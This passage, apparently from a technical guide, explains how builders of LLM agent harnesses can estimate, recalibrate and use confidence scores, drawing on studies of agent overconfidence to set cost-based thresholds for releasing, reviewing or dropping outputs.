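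This method requires four more answers and up to ten pairwise comparisons, and the computation grows quickly for agents. Lin and colleagues note that k samples at each of T steps take about k × T generations, so five samples at each step of a 30-step run would take 150. Repeating the whole run may be impossible, because a second run could send another email or delete another file.

When runs are safe to repeat, the builder has to decide what to compare across them. Bouchard and Chauhan ran three extra trajectories per task and tried several measures. One was the overlap between the types of action in two runs, which is the number of types they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one run looks up a booking, checks the refund policy and issues a refund, and another stops after checking the policy, the overlap is 2/3. For another measure, a separate model judged whether two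 runs reached the same outcome. Both measures were usually better at telling successful runs from failed ones than comparing the agent's closing messages, which often give only its own account of what it did.

Agreement between runs is not a reliable sign of success when the model makes the same mistake every time. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecoms tasks, and the outcome-agreement score had an AUROC of 0.34 on them. Most comparisons were between two failed runs, which can agree as closely as two successful ones.

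Sampling also does not always beat asking the model for a probability, even though it costs several times as much. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods, using ten samples, on six benchmarks of reasoning, code and image questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sampling had the higher AUROC on all six. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stated probability had the higher AUROC on all six, by 0.01 to 0.10, and was also better calibrated on all of them. The choice depends on the model, so a builder who changes models should repeat the comparison.

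### Activations inside the model

A builder who runs an open-weight model can read its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing each token. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) presents a probe that predicts success from these activations. The probe takes the final layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, and compresses the result to 64 numbers. A logistic regression trained on labelled runs then turns those numbers into a score.

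The researchers tested three open models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities, and it was the best of the four methods in eight of the nine model-task combinations. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already computes.

The method's main expense is labeling. Each environment had between 200 and about 1,000 tasks, all of which a program could grade, and each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of task. A builder without an answer key would have to pay experts for a similar number of labels and train a new probe after changing the model. The results don't show whether a probe trained on SQL queries would work on other tasks, or whether the method works as well in much larger models.

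### A separate reviewing agent

A reviewing agent reads the task and the work, looks for evidence, and estimates the chance of success. This method works with closed models and needs no labels. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that uses hidden tests to check whether a patch works. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success.

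The estimating agent gave estimates before, during and after the work. Before the work, it saw the task and could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the trajectory so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In a variant of this review, the agent was prompted to search for bugs before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
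|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% of steps | 67%, 63%, 47% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 58%, 37%, 17% |
| Mean estimate in ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE, ordinary review and bug search | 0.42, 0.30 | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.37, 0.24 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
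| AUROC, ordinary review and bug search | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.51, 0.57 | 0.55, 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers predicted a 73% success rate when the actual rate was 35%, and the other two models also greatly overestimated success. Across all models and methods, overconfidence was much more common than underconfidence. The agents gave 62% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of successful attempts less than a 30% chance.

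Confidence estimates fell during the work, but the average for runs that later succeeded stayed within 5 points of the average for runs that later failed. A harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped both kinds at about the same rate.

Estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews for all three models, although the agent had less information. The differences were not statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 in review. Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks, too few to detect anything but a large difference. If the difference is real, it may be because a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task, as the researchers suggest.

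The estimates also score worse than a constant guess. Predicting GPT's 35% success rate for every attempt would give a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23. GPT's agents scored 0.33 before the work, 0.40 in ordinary review and 0.31 after a bug search. The same calculation gives 0.17 for Gemini, whose best result was 0.51, and 0.20 for Claude, whose best was 0.26. This baseline requires knowing each agent's success rate, which you could estimate with a modest audit.

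### What the search for bugs changed

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced ECE for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, a patch that turned out to be wrong added a book identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the surrounding code and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still drop the field from the output and gave it 25%.

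For GPT, however, the average improvement came from lowering nearly all estimates by a similar amount. They fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed, a difference well within chance. The original estimates were about 39 points too high on average, so the harness could have improved calibration by subtracting 12 points itself. A uniform reduction does not change the order of the scores, and AUROC did not improve. The researchers also fitted the ordinary reviews to outcomes, which brought ECE down to 0.01. But because AUROC was only 0.58, the fit probably moved most estimates close to 35%, which would give a gate little basis for telling working patches from failing ones.

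Claude and Gemini showed signs of a real gain. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. AUROC rose for both, but neither increase was significant (p = 0.09 and 0.18). It makes sense for a builder to try the bug-search prompt and check, on labelled cases, whether it lowers the scores of wrong outputs more than those of right ones.

The researchers could measure all this only because they could use the benchmark's tests, which were hidden from the reviewers, as an answer key. A harness for market reports would have no answer key.

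### When models agree and are wrong

Models often share errors, so agreement among several reviewers is an unreliable substitute for an answer key. If three reviewers were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, all three would be right in 34% of cases and all three wrong in 3%. A unanimous verdict would then be right 93% of the time, but less often if the reviewers shared errors.

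Kaddour and colleagues got a different result when they compared the predictions that the three models made before starting work, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. The models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so nearly all the agreements must have been shared predictions of success, and most attempts at the tasks failed. This false consensus reflects a bias that the models share.

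With the bug-search prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Per 100 tasks, correct agreements rose from about 11 to about 17, and wrong ones fell from about 76 to about 27. Part of the change may come from timing, since the models searched for bugs after the work but made the standard estimates before it.

### What later studies found

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since this study, and later work is mixed on whether the problem persists. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Qwen2.5-32B the same 300 research questions. Gemini succeeded more often, at 72% compared with 66%, but its calibration error was about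 twice as large.

Zhang and colleagues found smaller calibration errors in newer models on SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.18 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the improvement comes from the success rate rising from 31% to nearly 60%, because a model that always claims success has a lower ECE when it succeeds more often. But AUROC also rose, from 0.70 to around 0.8, which a higher success rate alone would not explain.

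Telling agents about a specific risk helps only partly. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, let agents measure their work on development cases but used hidden cases for the final score. It gave each model the log of its own run, pointed out the difference between the two sets, and asked it to forecast its final score. The forecasts were still too high. They predicted only 27% of the actual drop in score where the hidden cases differed by design, and 55% where the development cases came with their answers.

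Later results also cast doubt on the idea that early estimates are as good as late ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents that search the web for hard-to-find facts. Halfway through, their mean confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%. Under all three ways of asking for it, confidence predicted success poorly early in the run and much better near the end. Perhaps a web-search agent learns near the end whether it has found its fact, whereas a code reviewer sees a patch that looks plausible whether or not it is correct.

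Having a reviewer break the task into parts seems more promising than asking for one overall judgement. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the agent completed its task. A model splits this into narrower claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "the change introduced no new defects". It then attaches steps from the trajectory to each claim and marks whether they support it, undermine it or leave it unverified. The "unverified" mark catches a common failure, where an agent stops without checking that its action worked. A separate call estimates the probability of each claim, and the method multiplies the results, so claims at 90% and 80% give 72%. This assumes that the claims are independent given the trajectory, which is at best approximately true.

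On three benchmarks of coding and office work, this method had a lower ECE and Brier score than asking for a single number, taking ten true-or-false votes, or using another model's token probabilities. It cost $0.04 to $0.07 per estimate. The token-probability method had a low calibration error but was barely better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Comparing the families

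Bouchard and Chauhan compared most of these families on the same runs. For each model and set of tasks, they took the best score in each family, then averaged its AUROC. The averages were 0.71 for agreement in actions, 0.69 for asking the model about its own run, 0.69 for agreement in outcomes, 0.63 for token probabilities and 0.60 for agreement in final messages. Picking the best score after seeing the results inflates the average of any family with several to choose from, but token probabilities had the most variants and still did poorly. The differences among the top three are too small to matter, since a typical confidence interval for a single result was about ±0.10. Asking the model takes one call, while the agreement scores took three extra runs, so asking is the natural starting point.

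Even that score should be compared with a trivial baseline. On simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than stated confidence did. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* helps explain such results. Its untrained 7-billion-parameter agent separated easy tasks from hard ones well, with an AUROC of 0.88. When the researchers compared runs of the same task, AUROC fell to 0.65, while the step count alone reached 0.75. A harness that uses confidence to pick the best of several attempts needs a score that can rank attempts at the same task, and a high AUROC across a mixed set of tasks is weak evidence that it can.

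There is less evidence from work without clear answers. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read another agent's analysis and code, then estimated how many of 100 repetitions, each with slightly different reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. The correlation between its estimates and the results of actual repetitions was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none. The supervisor mostly answered between 30 and 70, so it erred by hedging on everything rather than by being overconfident. Subtracting a fixed amount, as one might with coding agents' scores, would not help here.

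### Matching a score to access and budget

The builder's choice of scoring method depends mainly on access to the model, the budget for each output, and the supply of labels. It also depends on whether the agent's actions can be repeated safely. With any method, the harness should store the raw score with every output, along with the model and prompt that produced it, because the builder will need these records to compare scores once labels arrive.

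| What the builder has | Score to try first | Extra cost per output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, minimal budget | Stated probability at the end of the run | One line or one short call | Too high, and weak where failures leave no trace |
| Closed model, up to about $0.50 per output | Reviewer that searches for faults or scores separate claims | $0.04 to $0.52 in the coding studies | Accepts plausible work and shares the agent's blind spots |
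| Short answers, budget for several samples | Share of samples that agree, with semantic entropy | Four to nine more answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Repeated mistakes look like confidence |
| Runs that are safe to repeat | Agreement in actions or outcomes | Three or more full runs | High agreement among failed runs |
| Access to token probabilities | P(True), or an average over confidence digits | One short call | Varies widely between domains |
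| Open weights and several hundred labelled runs | Probe on activations | Almost none, after the cost of labels | Untested on other kinds of task, and needs retraining for a new model |

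## Turning the score into a probability for the whole run

Suppose experts audit 100 randomly chosen reports from a market-research agent. The agent's confidence in them averages 84.5%, but the experts accept only 50. Recalibration uses an audit like this to fit a function that maps raw scores to probabilities, and the harness then applies it to the score of every new report. This takes little effort and often works well, as long as new reports resemble the audited ones. It is harder for agents than for single answers, because many agent scores describe one step, while the gate usually needs the probability that the whole run will succeed.

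### Three ways to fit the function

Temperature scaling adjusts a score c with a single number, T:

q = σ(logit(c) / T),

where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) turns a probability into log-odds and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log-odds back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes every score away from it. The builder picks the T with the lowest log loss on the audited outputs, which is the average of −ln(the probability given to the actual verdict).

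Platt scaling adds a second number:

q = σ(a × logit(c) + b).

The raw score does not have to be a probability. Mammen and colleagues convert the output z of their activation probe into a probability with σ(az + b), where a multiplies the score, as 1/T does in temperature scaling, and b shifts all the scores up or down.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It chooses the probabilities qᵢ that minimise Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, subject to qᵢ ≤ qⱼ whenever the scores satisfy cᵢ ≤ cⱼ. To do this, it computes the share of right outputs at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever the higher score has the lower share.

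The table applies all three methods to the 100 audited reports.

| Raw score | Reports | Accepted | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| 85% | 30 | 12 (40%) | 54% | 47% | 42% |
| 75% | 20 | 9 (45%) | 53% | 38% | 42% |
| 60% | 10 | 3 (30%) | 51% | 30% | 30% |
| ECE (raw: 0.345) | | | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Brier score (raw: 0.357) | | | 0.248 | 0.236 | 0.234 |

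The best temperature is about 10.9, which pulls every score close to 50%. Temperature scaling does badly here because it can't move a score across 50%, and the experts rejected most of the reports at three of the four levels. Platt scaling can move scores across 50%. Its best fit has a = 0.55 and b = −1.08, so a raw score of 85%, with log-odds of 1.73, becomes σ(0.55 × 1.73 − 1.08), or 47%. Isotonic regression merges the 85% and 75% levels, because the experts accepted reports at 75% slightly more often, and gives both levels their combined rate of 21 out of 50.

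Isotonic regression always has an ECE of zero when it is fitted and tested on the same reports, so the builder should fit the function on some of the labelled outputs and measure ECE on the rest. If labels are scarce, the builder should rotate which outputs are used for fitting and which for testing.

A more flexible method generally needs more labels. Estimating a single success rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 labels, so 100 is a sensible starting point for temperature or Platt scaling. A common rule of thumb is to use isotonic regression only with about 1,000 labels or more, because it estimates each level almost separately. In the table, its 30% estimate for the lowest level comes from ten reports and has a margin of error of 28 points. A rough fit can still be better than no calibration when the raw scores are far off. On 300 question-answering runs, Lin and colleagues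 found that isotonic regression reduced calibration error in about three-quarters of random splits with only 25 labelled runs, and in almost all splits with 200.

### What a fit cannot add

These three fits preserve the order of the scores, so they cannot improve how well the scores separate right reports from wrong ones, and AUROC stays at 0.63. They still have a large effect on a gate. With raw scores, a gate that requires 80% would release 70 of the 100 reports, and experts would reject 32 of those 70. After any of the three fits, the gate would release none, which is correct because no group of these reports is right 80% of the time.

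Near-constant forecasts with a low ECE also occur in practice. In Mammen and colleagues' Python tasks, a recalibrated token-probability score for DeepSeek-Coder had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52. Its Brier score of 0.230 was about what a constant forecast at the model's 35.6% success rate would score. Lin and colleagues found the same with Llama-3.1-8B on simulated household tasks. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, so it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Isotonic regression cannot reverse an order, so it flattened the scores to a near-constant 11%. This cut ECE below 0.001 but left AUROC at 0.50. A Platt fit with a negative coefficient a would have reversed the order and raised AUROC to 0.71, but it would be risky to rely on such a score without knowing why the model's confidence was higher in failed runs.

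Training the model itself can improve discrimination. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewards an agent at every step with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the confidence it states and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. Training on recorded runs in three simulated environments raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of this gain reflects how far the run had gone, since a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86. With those two factors removed, the trained confidence still scored 0.63–0.81. In a further experiment, training a live agent cut ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12, but it used 2,880 runs whose outcomes a program could check, which is more labels than most builders without an answer key could collect.

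### Why confidence in steps does not multiply

If an agent is 90% likely to get each of two steps right, it is tempting to multiply and give the run an 81% chance. Multiplication is correct only if success at one step is independent of success at the other. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

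If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their correlation is 0.5, both succeed with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 if they are independent. Positive correlation is plausible in agents, because an agent that has understood the task is more likely to get every step right. The difference between the correlated and independent probabilities can grow quickly with the number of steps. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed in 35% of runs if they are independent, but in 90% of runs if they always succeed or fail together.

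Better calibration of the individual steps does not solve this. Lin and colleagues prove it with the example of a fair coin. Suppose a run has two steps, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

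The correct product uses conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Estimating these takes labelled runs, and fewer runs remain free of errors as they go on, so later steps have less usable data.

Overconfidence in individual steps may distort the probability for the whole run more than correlation between step errors does. Lin and colleagues joined unrelated questions into chains of four and counted a chain as correct only if all four answers were. Multiplying the model's confidence in each answer turned calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per question into errors of 0.36 to 0.53 per chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence accounted for 0.468 of the error, and the effect of correlation was about a tenth as large. But correlation was low because the questions were unrelated.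 It was clearer on the household tasks, where each action changes what the agent faces next. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the observed success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step by then, but 62% had none.

All of this assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that can notice a failure and try again. If a search succeeds 60% of the time and the agent gets two independent tries, it finds what it needs with probability 1 − 0.4², or 84%, whereas multiplying the two success rates would give 36%. Multiplication still works if a step counts as successful whenever the run can still succeed afterwards, but nobody can observe that while the agent is working.

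For these agents, it is better to predict the outcome of the run directly from its history so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* recommends the same target for another reason: many tasks have several valid paths, so there may be no fact about whether a particular step was "correct". Predicting the outcome also accounts for the steps used in recovering from errors. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, agents had undone the damage from their first error in about 60% of the runs that contained one, judging by how many steps an expert planner would still have needed. Yet no more than 10% of those runs succeeded, because the agents had used too many of their 50 allowed steps.

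### Checking the probability as the run proceeds

If a gate can stop an agent halfway through a run, the probability has to be calibrated at that point as well as at the end. Lin and colleagues propose a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each checkpoint, such as the end of every step, the harness records the estimated probability that the run will succeed. When the run ends, each of its checkpoints receives the run's final outcome as its label. The calculation is then the same as for ordinary ECE:

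TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) |ȳₘ − r̄ₘ|,

where n is the number of checkpoints, nₘ is the number in bin m, ȳₘ is the share of those that belong to successful runs, and r̄ₘ is their mean estimated probability. This needs one label per run and no labels for individual steps. Since checkpoints from the same run share an outcome, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs.

Pooling checkpoints from different stages can hide serious errors. Suppose an agent states a 60% chance of success at 100 early checkpoints and 100 late ones. If 80 of the early checkpoints and 40 of the late ones belong to successful runs, the overall success rate is 60% and TC-ECE is zero, even though the agent's estimate is 20 points too low early and 20 points too high late. The builder should also compute the signed gap at each stage, which is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate.

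Lin and colleagues measured these gaps for four models. Two had up to six steps to answer questions that required searching several documents, and two had up to 50 steps to perform simulated household tasks. For comparison, they used a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone.

| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap | TC-ECE | Better at ranking checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
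| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −10 points | +29 points | 0.125 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +25 points | +61 points | 0.248 | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | −12 points | +42 points | 0.209 | Step number |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | +30 points | +83 points | 0.650 | Step number |

Every model became more overconfident as its runs went on. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints, but even the lower end of its 95% interval is 33 points. Overconfidence probably grows because successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going late are mostly failing. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. An agent whose confidence doesn't fall as the run continues will therefore become overconfident.

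Stated confidence did not consistently rank checkpoints better than the step number. It did for Gemini, whose runs were so short and similar in length that the step number carried almost no information. The step number did better on the household tasks because failing runs used most of the budget. For Qwen3.5-9B, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence. Four models and two tasks are too few to show which will be better elsewhere, but the step number takes almost no computation to use as a baseline.

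A single fit for the whole run will not remove the late error. When the researchers applied isotonic regression to all of Qwen2.5-32B's checkpoints together, TC-ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late gaps hardly changed. A natural remedy is to include the step number t in the Platt formula:

q = σ(a × logit(c) + d × t + b).

Because this function uses information beyond the agent's confidence, it can also improve discrimination. It should use only information the harness has when it makes the decision. For example, a run's final length is a strong clue to whether it succeeded, but only a gate that acts after the run ends can use it.

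### A calibrator that reads the whole trajectory

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) introduced in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, takes this idea further. It computes 48 features from the token probabilities in a finished run and combines them in a logistic regression, q = σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of features and w holds their fitted weights. The features fall into four groups:

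- 19 describe how confidence changes, such as its average rise or fall from one step to the next.
- 14 describe the first and last steps, such as how evenly the model spread its probability in the last one.
- 10 describe how much confidence varies within steps.
- 5 describe the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens in each.

A reduced version drops features that contribute little, and kept between 5 and 23 on average, depending on the benchmark.

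The researchers tested HTC on eight benchmarks, which cover factual questions, mathematics, graduate-level science and general assistant tasks. Most had 500 runs. A model judge labelled each run by comparing the agent's answer with the known answer. On a subset, the judge agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time. The table shows ECE followed by AUROC for three of the benchmarks.

| Method | SimpleQA (facts) | GPQA (science) | Humanity's Last Exam |
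|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence in the last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced version | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

The higher AUROC on SimpleQA and GPQA shows that the path of a run contains information that the last step lacks. The large fall in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive, because the agent failed most of those questions and temperature scaling, which cannot bring a score below 50%, was bound to leave a large error. Platt scaling would probably have removed much of that error. The gain in AUROC there, from 0.628 to 0.644, better reflects what the extra features contributed.

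HTC's simplicity helps when labels are scarce. With 100 to 400 labelled runs from SimpleQA, it had lower error and varied less than neural networks trained on the same runs. Mammen and colleagues separately tested HTC on nine combinations of model and coding task. It ranked runs better than a recalibrated token-probability score in all nine, but had a higher ECE in five. Their activation probes did better still, so HTC mainly suits models that expose token probabilities but not activations.

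### When the task or the model changes

Zhang and colleagues also claim that an HTC calibrator can work on new tasks without retraining. Some of their results support this. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, compared with 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA itself.

The full results are much less encouraging. For GPT-4.1 and the reduced version, the paper reports all 56 pairings of a training benchmark with a different test benchmark. The average ECE across these is 0.24, compared with 0.07 for calibrators trained on the benchmark they were tested on. The transferred calibrator had the lower ECE in only five of the 56 pairings. The worst one, trained on Humanity's Last Exam and tested on high-school competition mathematics, had an ECE of 0.75.

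Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven of the benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The general calibrator had an ECE of 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself, which has only 165 tasks. But its AUROC was worse (0.647 compared with 0.686), and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A general calibrator may be a reasonable stopgap before the first audit, but these figures give little reason to keep it afterwards.

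A calibrator moved to a new set of questions can rank runs as well as one trained on those questions, yet give them much less accurate probabilities. When the researchers moved a calibrator from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, to Humanity's Last Exam, its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for one trained on the exam. The two ranked the runs equally well, with AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.644, but the transferred calibrator gave probabilities suited to much easier questions.

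When only the success rate has changed, a small audit of the new task may be enough to repair the fit. If the old success rate was π₀ and the new one is π₁, the correction is

logit(q′) = logit(q) + logit(π₁) − logit(π₀).

A run given a 60% chance of being right on a task where half of runs succeed would get 14% on a task where one in ten succeeds. This assumes that right outputs get the same spread of scores on both tasks, and that wrong outputs do too. If either spread changes, the builder has to refit the function that turns scores into probabilities.

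There is less evidence about what happens when the model changes. HTC's transfer tables report results for different tasks with the same model. Lin and colleagues looked for studies that tested a calibrator fitted to a large model on the runs of a smaller model trained to imitate it, and found none. They expect the calibrator to be too optimistic, because the smaller model will fail in situations that the larger one could handle.

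### When the harness picks the best of several

Calibration can also fail when neither the task nor the model has changed, because the harness picks outputs for their high scores. Suppose an agent proposes ten explanations for a fall in revenue. Each has a true 50% chance of being right, but the scores contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 65%, yet the explanation with that score is still right only half the time. With 100 explanations, the highest score would average about 75%.

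An ordinary audit can miss this problem. Suppose that across all the questions the agent handles, the true probabilities average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 points. Real differences then account for 80% of the variance in the scores (400 of 500), and noise for the rest. Outputs that score 65% will be right about 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62% of the time, which is close enough to pass almost any calibration audit. But if the ten explanations for one question each have a 50% chance of being right, all the differences between their scores are noise, and one that scores 65% still has only a 50% chance. This is a realistic danger because agents' scores tend to separate easy tasks from hard ones better than they separate attempts at the same task.

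The easiest remedy is to score the winner again with a fresh sample and use only the new score. In the example, the new score would average 50%. This removes random noise but not a lasting bias, such as a reviewer scoring confident prose too high, which would raise the second score as well. To correct for that bias, experts have to label a random sample of winners, and the builder has to fit the function to those labels. The fit will hold only when the harness chooses from roughly the same number of candidates, so the harness should record that number.

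A harness that checks confidence after every step and acts as soon as the score passes a threshold is also selecting high scores, because each check gives noise another chance to push the score over the threshold. The rule also determines which checkpoints the harness records, since a run produces no more of them once it stops. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend turning the rule off while measuring calibration, or correcting for its effect on the data.

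## Setting the rules for acting, checking, deferring and stopping

An 85% chance of being right is plenty for a line in an internal memo but far too low for a bank transfer. Before a gate can use a calibrated probability, the builder has to specify the value of a right output, the loss from a wrong one and the resources a check uses. These three figures determine the thresholds.

### Thresholds from costs

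Suppose a market-research agent makes a claim with probability p of being right. Releasing a right claim gains G, releasing a wrong one loses L, and dropping the claim gains and loses nothing. On average, releasing it is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(G + L). With G = $10 and L = $40, that threshold is 80%.

The harness can also send a claim to a reviewer, who costs c per claim and is assumed for now to make no mistakes. The reviewer passes right claims and blocks wrong ones, so review is worth pG − c. Review beats dropping the claim when p is above c/G. Releasing the claim unchecked beats review when the expected loss from an error, (1 − p)L, is less than c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c/L. If a review costs $4, the harness should drop claims below 40%, review those from 40% to 90%, and release those above 90%.

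| Chance of being right | Release unchecked | Review | Drop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$25.00 | −$1.00 | $0 | Drop |
| 60% | −$10.00 | $2.00 | $0 | Review |
| 80% | $0 | $4.00 | $0 | Review |
| 92% | $6.00 | $5.20 | $0 | Release |

Review is worthwhile only when c/G is below 1 − c/L, which here means when a review costs less than $8. If it costs more, the harness goes back to the single 80% threshold.

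Under this rule, overconfidence costs much more than underconfidence. If claims that the agent states at 92% are right only 70% of the time, the gate releases them at an average loss of $5 each, when review would have gained $3. If a claim stated at 70% actually has a 92% chance of being right, the gate sends it to review, which earns an average of $5.20 instead of the $6 from releasing it.

The same payoffs can be used to compare whole gates on labelled outputs. In the audit of 100 reports used earlier to illustrate recalibration, a gate using the raw scores would release the 40 reports scored 95%, of which experts accepted only 26, and review the other 60, losing $300 in total. With the Platt-scaled probabilities, it would release none, review the 70 highest-scoring reports and drop the rest, gaining $100. AUROC is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from calibration.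 The fit used these same reports, however, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

Few builders know G and L exactly, but a rough range is often enough. If a wrong claim might cost from $20 to $80, the upper threshold lies between 80% and 95%, and the lower one stays at 40%. The harness can then review everything between 40% and 95% until the builder has a better estimate.

### Fallible reviewers, irreversible actions and limited time

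Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer passes a share s of right claims and a share f of wrong ones, review is worth

psG − (1 − p)fL − c.

With s = 90%, f = 20% and the same costs as before, review is best only between 71% and 85%. Below that range the harness should drop the claim, and above it the reviewer's errors and fee outweigh the benefit of catching mistakes.

A cheap reviewer can be worth less than an expensive one. The model judge in the earlier audit example passed 66 of the 70 outputs that experts accepted and 14 of the 30 that they rejected. Even if the judge cost nothing, releasing what it passed would earn 66 × $10 − 14 × $40 = $100, or $1 per output. A perfect reviewer costing $4 per output would earn $3 per output after that cost. The formula also assumes that s and f are the same at every level of confidence. That is doubtful for a model that is prone to the same mistakes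 as the agent, because it will tend to pass the errors the agent was confident about. The builder should measure both rates on labelled claims from the confidence band sent for review.

L is smaller when an action can be undone. Suppose a claim goes into a draft, where someone notices an error three times in four and fixes it for $4. The expected loss from a wrong claim is then 0.75 × $4 + 0.25 × $40 = $13, and the upper threshold falls to 1 − 4/13, or 69%. The harness could add a claim that is 75% likely to be right directly to the draft, but should have it reviewed before emailing it to the client. An irreversible action that would lose $4,000 if wrong needs a 99.9% probability of being right. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is that reliable would take about 3,000 audited outputs with no errors. A builder without such a record should send these actions to a person whatever the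 score.

Review helps most when, without it, releasing and dropping a claim would have the same expected value. Here that happens at 80% confidence, where review adds $4, compared with $2 at 60% and $2 at 85%. When there are more claims than reviewers can handle, they should therefore start with claims near 80%, not with the least confident ones. One way to ration their time is to raise c in the formulas until they can handle the queue. Raising it from $4 to $6 narrows the review band from 40–90% to 60–85%.

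### Matching the response to the source of doubt

These formulas do not distinguish between sources of doubt, so they can send a claim to a reviewer who cannot help. A forecast of a coin flip has a probability of 50%, which falls in the review band, but an analyst would know no more about the coin than the agent does. The analyst would pass right and wrong forecasts at the same rate, so review would always be worse than the better of releasing the forecast and dropping it. The harness should therefore identify the source of the doubt before it applies the cost rule.

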